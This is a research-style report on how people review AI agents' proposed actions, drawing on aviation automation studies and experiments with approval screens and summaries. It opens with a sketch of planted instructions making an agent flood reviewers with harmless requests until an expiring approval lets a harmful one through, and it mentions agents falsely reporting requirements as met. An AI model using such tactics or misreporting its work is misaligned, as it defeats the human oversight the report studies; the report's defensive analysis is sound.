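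If the software lets actions proceed when requests expire, an attacker who can plant instructions for an agent could also make it send dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one, so that the reviewer doesn't reach it in time. If the software refused expired requests instead, this attack would delay the company's work but wouldn't send the file.

Escalation works best when the second person has time to spare. Two people sharing a queue can keep up with a workload that would overwhelm one person, but a manager who already has a backlog will only add to the delay.

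If the agent waits, the situation may change before the reviewer answers. For instance, the agent could change an email's recipient in the meantime, and the reviewer's approval would then apply to an email nobody had checked. Hossain and colleagues' design ties each approval to the exact arguments the reviewer saw and checks again if they change.

Refusing or waiting is usually safest when the action is irreversible and a delay does little harm, as with the invoice email. It can be the wrong choice when doing nothing causes harm. After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Waiting is also a problem when an agent asks to block an intruder from a company's network, because the intruder can keep stealing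 data in the meantime. The company could let the agent cut off the intruder's access at once and have a person decide later whether to restore it.

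## What happened when pilots had to consent to a machine's proposals?

Long before AI agents existed, aviation researchers studied management by consent, in which a machine proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it. An airliner's flight computer can work this way. Pilots should be good at reviewing its proposals because they have trained on the machine, they know the purpose of the flight, and a mistake in a real aircraft could kill them too.

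### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to deal with a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it.

Suppose the agent in the invoice case recommends sending report.csv, and the trace on the same screen shows that it copied raw rows into the file. A reviewer who approves because the agent recommended it makes an error of commission. If the trace is instead closed, a reviewer who approves without opening it because the screen's warning area is empty makes an error of omission. The two reviewers need different help, because the first had the evidence in view and gave it too little weight, while the second never looked for it.

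Complacency is a failure to check the machine often enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, reports that complacency arises when people have several things to do at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A programmer who writes code in one window while an agent works in another is in that position. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet who were in the same position in 1972. They were preoccupied with a burned-out indicator light for the landing gear and didn't notice that the aircraft was slowly descending into the Florida Everglades.

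Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. They find that both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The bias also affects teams, so a second reviewer who reads the same screen may repeat the first one's mistake.

Research for the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, found that cockpit automation was harder for crews to monitor because it was so reliable. An AI agent that has worked well for months could be harder to review for the same reason.

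### Thirty pilots and eight descents

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. Air traffic control issued clearances (instructions such as a new altitude or route), and the pilots decided whether to let the automation carry them out. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or step in. The method resembles a seeded test. Hahn and Hansman (1992) had used a similar method earlier in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, issuing unacceptable clearances to see whether pilots would notice.

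Some of the conflicts were goal conflicts, where the clearance itself was a bad idea, and others were implementation conflicts, where the clearance was sound but the automation carried it out badly. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), an earlier paper by the same researchers, divides these categories further. The agent examples in the table are invented for comparison.

| Conflict | What is wrong | A similar fault in an agent's proposal |
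|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The instruction breaks another rule or limit | A colleague asks the agent to send raw rows to someone who may see only totals |
| Impossible goal | The instruction doesn't fit the current situation | The agent is to attach a report that nobody has written |
| Does less than expected | Part of the job is missing | The email goes out without its attachment |
| Does more than expected | The automation adds something | The email contains the totals and the raw rows |
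| Does it differently | The method is unexpected or undesirable | The agent posts the totals at a public link |

A cockpit example of an impossible goal is a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft.

The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected.

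A pilot can judge a goal by comparing it with what they already know, such as the aircraft's altitude and the rules for the route. To catch a badly executed clearance, the pilot has to predict what the computer should do and then find out what it is actually doing. Olson and Sarter concluded from the pilots' performance and spoken comments that both steps were difficult, because the pilots had trouble forming expectations about the system and it gave them poor feedback.

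### Why pilots missed the extra actions

In Olson's example from the Boeing 757, when a pilot selects a different landing runway, the flight computer deletes the altitude limits that the pilot had set for the descent. This makes sense if the new runway means landing in the opposite direction, because the old limits may no longer apply. But sometimes the new runway is parallel to the old one, and the controller still expects the aircraft to meet the limits. The computer can't prompt the pilot to specify which case applies, so it deletes the limits in both. Pilots often don't notice, and the aircraft can then miss an altitude that the controller assigned.

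Pilots miss the deletion partly because of how they check. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved away from scanning all the instruments and instead look at particular ones to confirm that an expected change has happened. This should work well when the computer fails to make that change, but it works badly when the computer makes additional changes, because the pilot sees the expected one and has no reason to look further. For example, a pilot who selects a new runway and checks only that it appears on the display won't discover that the computer has also deleted the limits.

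A survey of 276 pilots at a US airline, published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2010), fits this explanation. After a route change that required reprogramming the flight computer, 61.6% said they checked the navigation mode at least 86% of the time. After an interruption, such as a problem in the cabin, only 20.3% said they checked the automation mode that often. Reprogramming gives a pilot something specific to confirm, which an interruption doesn't. These are the pilots' own estimates, so the true rates could be lower.

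Reviewers of an agent's commands face the same difficulty. When `cargo build` runs a hidden malicious script, the program still builds, so a reviewer who checks only whether it built will conclude that they were right to approve the command.

### Finding the page and still missing the error

Olson reports that nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the flight computer page with the necessary evidence still failed to detect the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

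Pilots also had to find the page. A flight computer holds far more data than it can display at once, so a pilot has to realise that a piece of information matters and then remember where it is. Researchers call this the keyhole property. The chance of detecting such an error is therefore

share detected = share who open the page × share of those who recognise the error

If half the pilots opened the page and three-quarters of those recognised the error, about 38% of all the pilots would catch it. The half is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a check can be poor even when each of its two steps works moderately well. An approval prompt that hides the trace or the full parameters behind a button also relies on the reviewer to open them and then recognise any error.

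The experiment also compared text with graphic displays. Olson's dissertation on this research, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), lists the type of conflict, time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation as contributors to missed conflicts. It doesn't list display format, which suggests that switching between text and graphics made little difference. But the layout of the flight computer page clearly mattered. A graphic may be easier to read than text, but it won't show that an altitude limit has been deleted unless the designer made it do so.

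High trust in air traffic control understandably contributed to mistakes, because pilots who assume that a controller's instruction is sound won't look for a bad goal. A reviewer might treat a request from a senior colleague the same way. Low trust in the automation also contributed, which is more surprising, since we would expect distrustful pilots to check more carefully. Perhaps the pilots who trusted the automation least also understood it least, and so were worse at predicting what it would do. If so, warning reviewers that an agent is unreliable won't help much unless they also learn what to look for.

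### Two crashes

Olson's report also describes accidents that show how these failures can develop in flight. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected change of approach, which left them rushed. They meant to fly to a point called ROZO but entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned almost 180 degrees while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise they were off course, and the aircraft crashed into a mountain. A human colleague would probably have asked why they wanted to turn away from the airport, but the computer couldn't detect that the command was strange.

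In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg after its crew tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees. The autopilot was in another mode, in which the same input meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The crew could have read their entry back correctly and still not have known what it would do. An agent's raw command can mislead a reviewer for the same reason. A command to delete everything in the current folder may be harmless in a temporary folder and disastrous in one that holds customer records, so the reviewer needs to know which folder the agent is in.

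### Pilots want to be asked, except when they are busy

In a survey, 206 airline pilots compared management by consent, management by exception and full automation. They strongly preferred consent, most often because it gave them control. But their preferences shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task wasn't critical.

Delegating tasks that aren't critical makes sense because it leaves more attention for the ones that are. Dropping the consent requirement just because people are busy is riskier. In the experiment, pilots missed more conflicts under time pressure even when the automation needed their consent. Under management by exception, the automation would also carry out any action they were too busy to look at.

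In the survey, 78.2% of respondents also said they had been surprised by their aircraft's automation. Many had found it too easy to override, many had found it too difficult, and some had experienced both. Pilots understandably want to stay in control, but consent gives them control only if they know what they are agreeing to.

Claude Code users who turn off approval prompts may be making a similar choice. They may value being asked about an important action but not want to answer fifty other questions first.

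### Describing the problem or recommending an action

A machine can help a person by describing the situation or by recommending what to do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two kinds of help in a study of 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that gave information about the icing, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The researchers also varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilot was familiar with the icing condition, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

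Pilots in both aided groups handled the icing better than unaided pilots when the aid's information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. The harm was greatest for pilots with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

One likely reason is that a pilot who sees a status display describing the ice has to consider how the aircraft should be behaving before choosing a response, and may then notice that the description is wrong. A pilot who follows a command can skip this step. Mistakes are harder to spot in an unfamiliar situation because the pilot has less experience to check the description against.

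Whether an imperfect aid is worth having depends on how often it is right and how much damage it does when it is wrong. If it is right in a share *p* of cases, then

average benefit = *p* × gain when right − (1 − *p*) × loss when wrong

A display helps on average only if *p* is greater than loss ÷ (gain + loss). If a wrong description does as much harm as a right one does good, the status display has to be right more than half the time. If a wrong command does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the command display has to be right more than 80% of the time. These ratios are invented, but the experiment implies that a command display needs to be more reliable than a status display that offers the same gain.

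Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Each group had only nine pilots, so differences among the pilots could explain some of the difference in results between the displays.

The usual approval prompt is closer to a command display. "Send report.csv to the auditor?" is phrased as a question, but the agent has already chosen the action and the reviewer only has to agree. A consequence statement is closer to a status display, since it describes what would happen and leaves the judgement to the reviewer. Pilots can benefit from a command display whenever its advice is right, but a reviewer helps almost only when the agent is wrong, which is when the command display did the most harm.

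### Numbers or a shape when time is short

How quickly people can take in a screen also depends on its format. Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, trained 20 people, aged 18 to 28, to identify which of four states a system was in from the values of four variables. Half saw the values as digits, and the other half saw them as a four-sided polygon that changed with the values. Everyone had to reach 90% accuracy before the timed tests.

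Coury and Boulette then limited the viewing time to each person's own average during training, to half of it, and finally to about a quarter. People read the polygon about twice as fast, so the same fraction gave them much less time. Arranging the results by the average number of seconds makes the comparison fairer:

| Viewing time | Correct with digits | Correct with polygon |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 98% | 93% |
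| 3.7 seconds | 90% | Not tested |
| 1.8 seconds | 88% | 81% |
| 0.9 seconds | 58% | 80% |
| 0.6 seconds | Not tested | 73% |

People did somewhat better with digits than with the polygon when they had 1.8 seconds, but much better with the polygon when they had 0.9 seconds. More than half of the errors under the tightest limits were failures to answer in time, which suggests that the digits often took too long to read rather than misled people.

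People did well with the polygon when the values clearly belonged to one state, because each state had a recognisable shape. But they made many more mistakes when the values were close to the border between states, even when they had more time. With digits, they handled borderline cases about as well as clear ones until the time limit became severe. Coury and Boulette therefore suggested showing both formats together.

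A coloured risk label on an approval prompt might work like the polygon. It could help a hurried reviewer recognise an obviously dangerous command, such as one that erases a disk, but it would probably help less with report.csv, which looks almost exactly like a legitimate attachment. Reviewers in the approval-screen experiment took far longer over each decision than these participants did, so most would have had time to read the details. A format chosen for half-second glances could give them less detail without making them much faster.

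### Are experts less prone to automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts are also prone to automation bias, which leaves open whether they are less prone to it than other people. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to explain why automation bias is strong in some experiments with AI advice and weak or absent in others.

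Much of the difference seems to depend on who took part and what they had to do. Five of the studies that found bias recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more tested experts on work unlike their own. Another three gave experts tasks that matched their real work and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts and suitable tasks. The survey counts nine studies with bias but describes ten, though the pattern doesn't depend on any one study.

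Experts' greater knowledge may explain the pattern, but experts also care more about the result and aren't trying to finish as many paid tasks as possible. Ziadeh and Knoche think a lack of incentive explains much of the bias in earlier studies. They also note that many of the tasks in those studies involved predicting the future, which is harder and may lead people to rely more on a machine. To separate knowledge from motivation, researchers would have to give experts and beginners the same task with the same reward for getting it right.

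Experience can also make people commit faster, which helps only if they have chosen the right source. *Development of a theoretical model of pilot decision making with conflicting information* describes research in which highly experienced people were more decisive, but notes that experience has had mixed effects when sources of information disagree.

The pilots in the consent experiment were experts using a familiar type of aircraft, but they missed many conflicts. This is compatible with the survey, because a person without automation bias can still lack information. If the computer deletes an altitude limit without making the change noticeable, a careful expert may miss it as easily as a careless one. Experts can also follow bad advice in their own work, as some of the pathology professionals appeared to do.

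The pattern Ziadeh and Knoche found is another reason to think developers working on their own projects would catch more dangerous commands than Anthropic's hired testers did. But those developers are also more likely to be busy with other work while the agent runs, and experts become complacent too.

### How similar are pilots and reviewers?

The cockpit experiments most resemble agent approval when a proposal looks correct but the machine adds something dangerous. In both settings, a person accepts an action that a computer has worked out, often without seeing all of its effects. People naturally check whether the expected result appeared, but that check doesn't reveal what else the machine did.

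Each pilot flew eight descents, each containing a conflict. Reviewers of AI agents' actions see far more proposals, and harmful ones are much rarer, so habituation and the rarity of harm should make them miss more problems than the pilots did.

Reviewers usually have an important advantage over pilots because an agent can wait, while an aircraft keeps descending as the pilot thinks. A reviewer can leave an email unsent for ten minutes and open the attachment. A company gives up much of this advantage if it sets a short deadline or fills the review queue.

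Because the stakes differ, people reviewing an AI agent's actions could be more or less careful than the pilots in these experiments. The pilots were in no danger, so they had less reason to be careful than on a real flight. A developer whose own files are at risk may take an approval more seriously than a pilot takes a simulated descent. But a reviewer's mistakes may harm only a customer or another department, and the reviewer may never hear about them.

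Training matters because it gives people something to compare a proposal with. A flight computer follows fixed rules, so a pilot can learn that changing the runway deletes the altitude limits and check for that next time. A language model may choose a different method each time it does the same job. Reviewers can still learn which commands are dangerous, but they can't learn every side effect to expect from an agent. They may also know less about the goal if someone else requested the work.

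The flight computers in Olson's report couldn't sense the pilot's intentions or ask about an ambiguous instruction, and they often didn't explain their actions. An agent can ask, "Did you mean ROZO?" or explain that it deleted a limit because it assumed a change of direction. This could help with the conflicts that pilots found hardest, provided the explanation is true. A confident but false explanation could make a reviewer less likely to check.

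To measure how much these differences matter, researchers could plant some proposals that have a bad goal and others that have a good goal but add a harmful step, then compare how often reviewers refuse each kind. If reviewers resemble the pilots, they will refuse more of the proposals with bad goals. Running the same test with developers on their own projects and with hired testers would also show how much knowing and caring about the work helps.

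## Do decision summaries help reviewers more than raw payloads do?

Pilots often missed changes that the flight computer made without alerting them. An approval prompt could avoid this by describing an action's effects as well as naming it. In the experiments so far, reviewers catch more harmful actions when the screen shows more than the raw payload. It is less clear whether a summary helps beyond the facts it contains, and in one experiment a well-organised summary made people more confident in wrong answers.

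### The same requests on four screens

The most direct evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens:

- The one-line prompt described the action briefly.
- The raw payload screen added the exact arguments.
- The trace screen added the user's original instruction and a full log of events in time order.
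- The consequence screen had the same facts as the trace screen, but it linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in one sentence above the buttons.

Twenty people used each screen. After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions about actions an agent proposed while handling email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing, for 960 decisions in all. Six of the 12 actions were harmless and six broke the user's instructions. No screen marked which actions were violations.

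| | One-line prompt | Raw payload | Trace | Consequence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals approved | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) |
| Harmless proposals approved | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
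| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

People with the consequence statement approved about a quarter of the harmful proposals, compared with more than half for the one-line prompt. They also refused more harmless proposals, took twice as long and found the work much harder.

The consequence statement lowered unsafe approvals by 19 percentage points compared with the raw payload. If we treat every decision as independent, the true difference is probably between 7 and 31 points. Each person judged six harmful proposals, so the decisions aren't fully independent and the real range is somewhat wider, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

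This doesn't show that summaries are better than payloads, because the two screens also differ in content. Reviewers with the raw payload never saw the user's instruction, so in the invoice case they couldn't have known that the user wanted only totals, however clearly the screen presented the email.

### Was it the information or the arrangement?

The trace screen contains every fact on the consequence screen, so it separates the two explanations. Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 points from the one-line prompt to the consequence screen. Adding the payload, the instruction and the log accounted for 22.5 of those points, so almost three-quarters of the improvement came from giving people more information.

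Arranging that information around the consequence accounts for the other 8.3 points, but the evidence for this effect is weak. After adjusting for task type, task length, decision order, and differences between participants and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence statement could therefore have prevented many unsafe approvals, made no difference, or caused a few more.

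The other comparisons between these two screens are similarly uncertain:

| | Consequence statement compared with trace | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approvals | 7.9 points lower | 19.7 lower to 3.8 higher |
| Legitimate approvals | 1.7 points lower | 10.9 lower to 7.5 higher |
| Comprehension | 5.1 points higher | 4.1 lower to 14.8 higher |
| Time per decision | 5.4 s faster | 0.1 to 11.0 s faster |

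Only the interval for the time saving excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis, so they call it exploratory. If precision improves with sample size in the usual way, an experiment would need roughly 90 people per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 7.9 points.

Better judgement doesn't explain the whole fall in unsafe approvals from the one-line prompt to the consequence statement. Pooling the decisions for each screen gives these signal detection measures:

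| | One-line prompt | Raw payload | Trace | Consequence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

With the consequence statement, people were better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones, and they were also more willing to refuse proposals in general. If they had refused only 8.3% of harmless proposals, as people with the one-line prompt did, they would have caught about 65% of the harmful ones instead of 76%. By this estimate, about 20 of the 31 points came from better judgement and the rest from being more willing to refuse.

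Wrong descriptions of icing misled pilots less than wrong commands did. Hossain and colleagues showed only correct consequence statements, so they didn't test how people respond to wrong ones. They recommend testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

### Violations spread over several steps

The consequence statement seemed to help with most kinds of violation, but not with those that depended on a connection across several steps. These groups overlap, so a single proposal can count in more than one row:

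| Kind of violation | Approved with trace | Approved with consequence statement |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| In a 12-step task | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Dependent on a connection across several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

A one-sentence summary may leave out too much when data passes through several files. Suppose an agent copies raw invoice rows into a spreadsheet, builds a second workbook from it, saves that workbook in a folder and asks to share the folder with the auditor. The summary might correctly describe the folder as containing a file derived from raw invoice rows. The reviewer would still have to trace the steps to learn whether the agent kept the individual rows or added them up along the way, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing a small diagram of each file's origins or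 explaining the connection step by step.

However, people approved these violations only 23% of the time with either screen, below the trace screen's overall rate of 32.5%, so the violations weren't especially hard to catch. The only thing left to explain is why the consequence statement didn't help. Chance could have hidden a benefit, because with 30 decisions per screen, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%.

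The scenarios may also have made violations unrealistically easy to spot. Two-thirds of the violations were cumulative, so the raw payload lacked the evidence needed to recognise them. Yet people with the raw payload refused 68 of the 120 harmful proposals. If they saw the same mix of violations, they refused at least 28 of the 80 cumulative ones (35%), even if they caught all 40 local ones. They refused only 10% of harmless proposals, so something about the harmful ones must have looked suspicious even without the history. An email with report.csv attached might give no such hint, in which case reviewers with the raw payload would do worse in practice than in the experiment.

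### If only one proposal in a hundred is harmful

Half of the proposals in the experiment were harmful, far more than most reviewers would see. The formula for harms prevented roughly estimates what the same rates would mean if 10 of every 1,000 proposals were harmful. The table also uses median times in place of averages.

| Per 1,000 proposals | One-line prompt | Raw payload | Trace | Consequence statement |
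|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals refused (of 10) | 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Harmless proposals refused (of 990) | 82.5 | 99.0 | 123.8 | 140.3 |
| Time spent reviewing | 4.5 h | 6.5 h | 10.7 h | 9.2 h |

Reviewers shown the consequence statement would stop about 3 more harmful proposals than those shown the one-line prompt, but they would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones. Leaving aside the extra time, the trade is worthwhile if a harm is more than about 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. A company would accept 19 needless refusals to avoid losing its customer database, but not to avoid a badly named file.

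These rates probably wouldn't carry over to real use, because people refuse less often when harm is rare. Claude Code's users, for example, refuse about 3% of prompts. Suppose people refused 3% of harmless proposals with every screen, but distinguished harmful from harmless as well as they did in the experiment. They would catch about 27% of harmful proposals with the one-line prompt, 33% with the raw payload, 39% with the trace and 46% with the consequence statement. Per 1,000 proposals, the consequence statement would stop about two more harms than the one-line prompt, without adding needless refusals.

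Consequence statements can help only if people keep reading them. The volunteers spent about 20 minutes on 12 decisions, while a developer may see hundreds of prompts in a session. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. A statement that always appears in the same place and usually describes something harmless could become as easy to ignore as any other warning.

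### Checking the work of a browser agent

Microsoft researchers found a different problem with summaries when they asked people to check an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a browser agent that displays its plan, each action, short summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

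The first study used the existing screen. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing a website's tuna appetisers, and working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 produced a wrong result.

The aquarium task went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer. In the pizza task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

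Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many either checked only the final answer or looked further only if something seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants used each kind of summary to judge three answers, two of which were wrong.

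| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The specification, which comes closest to a decision summary, had the best results. But each design had its own set of tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier to judge. People also took over two minutes longer with it, and they went back to the full trace more often because they found it hard to connect its list with what the agent had done.

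The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original screen and four with a redesigned one, and half the answers on each screen were wrong. The redesigned screen kept the trace but added requirements and assumptions, each linked to the evidence. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent couldn't confirm it, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

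| | Original screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Based on counts derived from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, people caught the same number of wrong answers with the original and redesigned screens. They rejected two fewer right answers with the redesigned screen, which accounts for all of the small gain in accuracy.

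Participants who caught an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the redesigned screen, although the interval for this difference includes zero. Those who missed an error were more confident in the wrong answer when they used the redesigned screen. The interval for that difference barely excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors per screen.

### Why a reasonable process can mislead

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Another accepted an answer because the steps seemed logical.

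The aquarium task shows how this happens. An agent can find the ticket prices, add them up for four visits, subtract the price of the passes, and still get the wrong answer because it guessed the youth price. A reviewer who asks "Would I have done it this way?" will answer yes, because the steps are sensible and the mistake is inside one of them. A flowchart makes the sequence easy to check but hides details like the guessed price, which may explain why people caught the fewest errors with it.

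A reasonable-looking process is good evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers rarely have one. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable-looking process would then raise the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only about 53%.

Leaving out the process isn't a good solution either, because participants felt lost without it and some used it to find errors. One participant noticed from the steps that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer mentioned having a child, which was one of the task's criteria.

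The redesigned screen had a related weakness. When the agent wrongly stated in its trace that it had met a requirement, the researchers deliberately gave that requirement a green tick, because a real system that relied on the trace would make the same mistake. They suspect the rows of ticks helped raise participants' confidence. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In the invoice case, an accurate green tick beside "Send the auditor the totals" could still distract the reviewer from the raw rows in the same file.

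AWS wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning and the possible consequences. The Microsoft studies suggest treating the reasoning with particular care, because it can look sound when the result is wrong. The approval-screen experiment provides somewhat better support for showing the consequences.

### Can reviewers tell when they have missed something?

Reviewers can also be overconfident without a summary. Dissanayake and colleagues gave their participants no summary, yet in 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who found and fixed the defect were only slightly more confident. Time was a better indicator of success, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. A company that asked its reviewers how confident they felt would therefore learn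 little about whether its approval screen worked.

Reviewers' confidence ratings seemed to improve in the approval-screen experiment. Hossain and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The score was 0.210 with the one-line prompt, 0.187 with the raw payload, 0.164 with the trace and 0.143 with the consequence statement.

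This doesn't contradict the Microsoft result. The Brier score covers all decisions and can improve just because people are right more often, so it could have improved even if the people who approved a harmful action became more certain that it was safe. The summaries also differed in quality, since the consequence statements were always correct but some of the green ticks were wrong.

### Asking programmers to choose

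An agent can also present alternatives before it does the work. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor add-on that turns design choices into yes-or-no questions. For example, a programmer adding access rules to a website for academic papers might see "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" The add-on gives an argument for each answer and links to the relevant code. It keeps the programmer's answers in an editable list and writes tests to check that the finished program follows them.

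Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, did one 25-minute task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, which usually wrote a plan for them to review. Both tools used the same language model. Afterwards, without looking at the program, the participants described the rules they had put into it, such as who could see a paper's reviews. The researchers then compared these descriptions with what the program did.

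On average, 4.7% of the rules people described contradicted the program when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. People described about 11 rules per task, so that is roughly one wrong rule for every two people with Aporia and slightly more than one per person with Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, although the program still let those users open the paper itself.

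People may have understood their programs better because they thought about them more. They made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and 13.5 times as many in answer to a question from the tool, but didn't report a significantly higher workload. Aporia's tests may have helped too, although most participants didn't always engage with them and some found them too long. Participants preferred the list of decisions, which they could take in at a glance.

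Showing people a choice doesn't guarantee that they consider it. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of Aporia's questions. But long plans have the same problem. Another participant said of Claude Code's plan, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

Kasibatla and colleagues measured what people understood, not whether they would refuse a dangerous action. Understanding probably helps, since a programmer who wrongly believes a paper is private won't see the risk in publishing its address. But the researchers planted no harmful proposals, so they couldn't measure how often people would catch one.

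### Why do users reject more plans than commands?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of the permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that people look more closely at plans. If that were the reason, it would be a strong argument for asking reviewers to approve goals and methods instead of individual commands.

But people can reject a plan for reasons other than danger. They may want a different design, remember a requirement they forgot to mention, or decide that the agent should do less. In the first Microsoft study, seven of the 12 participants added personal preferences while planning. Users have little reason to have a preference about a command like `npm test`. Plans are also easy to change because the agent hasn't done the work yet.

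A plan also contains many decisions, and a user might reject it over any one of them. If each decision had an independent 3% chance of being unacceptable, the user would reject 39% of plans with 16 decisions. The gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands could therefore arise even if people examined each decision in a plan as closely as they examine a command.

A rejected command isn't always dangerous either. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends refusing with a comment that proposes a safer alternative, which it describes as often the fastest way forward. Some of the 3% may therefore reflect users steering the agent.

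According to the handbook, users can also press Ctrl+E at some prompts to get an explanation of the command and its risk. This could help someone who already has doubts, but a person who clicks "yes" out of habit won't see it.

Anthropic doesn't report why people rejected plans or how many of the rejected plans were harmful. To test whether users pay closer attention to plans than to permission prompts, researchers could plant the same harmful step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, then compare how often each group catches it.

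### Which parts of a decision summary have researchers tested?

None of these experiments compared a full decision summary with a raw payload and counted how many harmful actions people approved.

| Study | Goal | Uncertainty | Alternatives | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | The user's original instruction | Not tested separately | None | Approval of harmful and harmless actions |
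| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Requirements for a correct answer | Assumptions and unconfirmed requirements | Only implied by the assumptions | Judgement of finished answers |
| Kasibatla and colleagues | The feature the programmer asked for | None | Two answers, with an argument for each | Understanding of the finished program |

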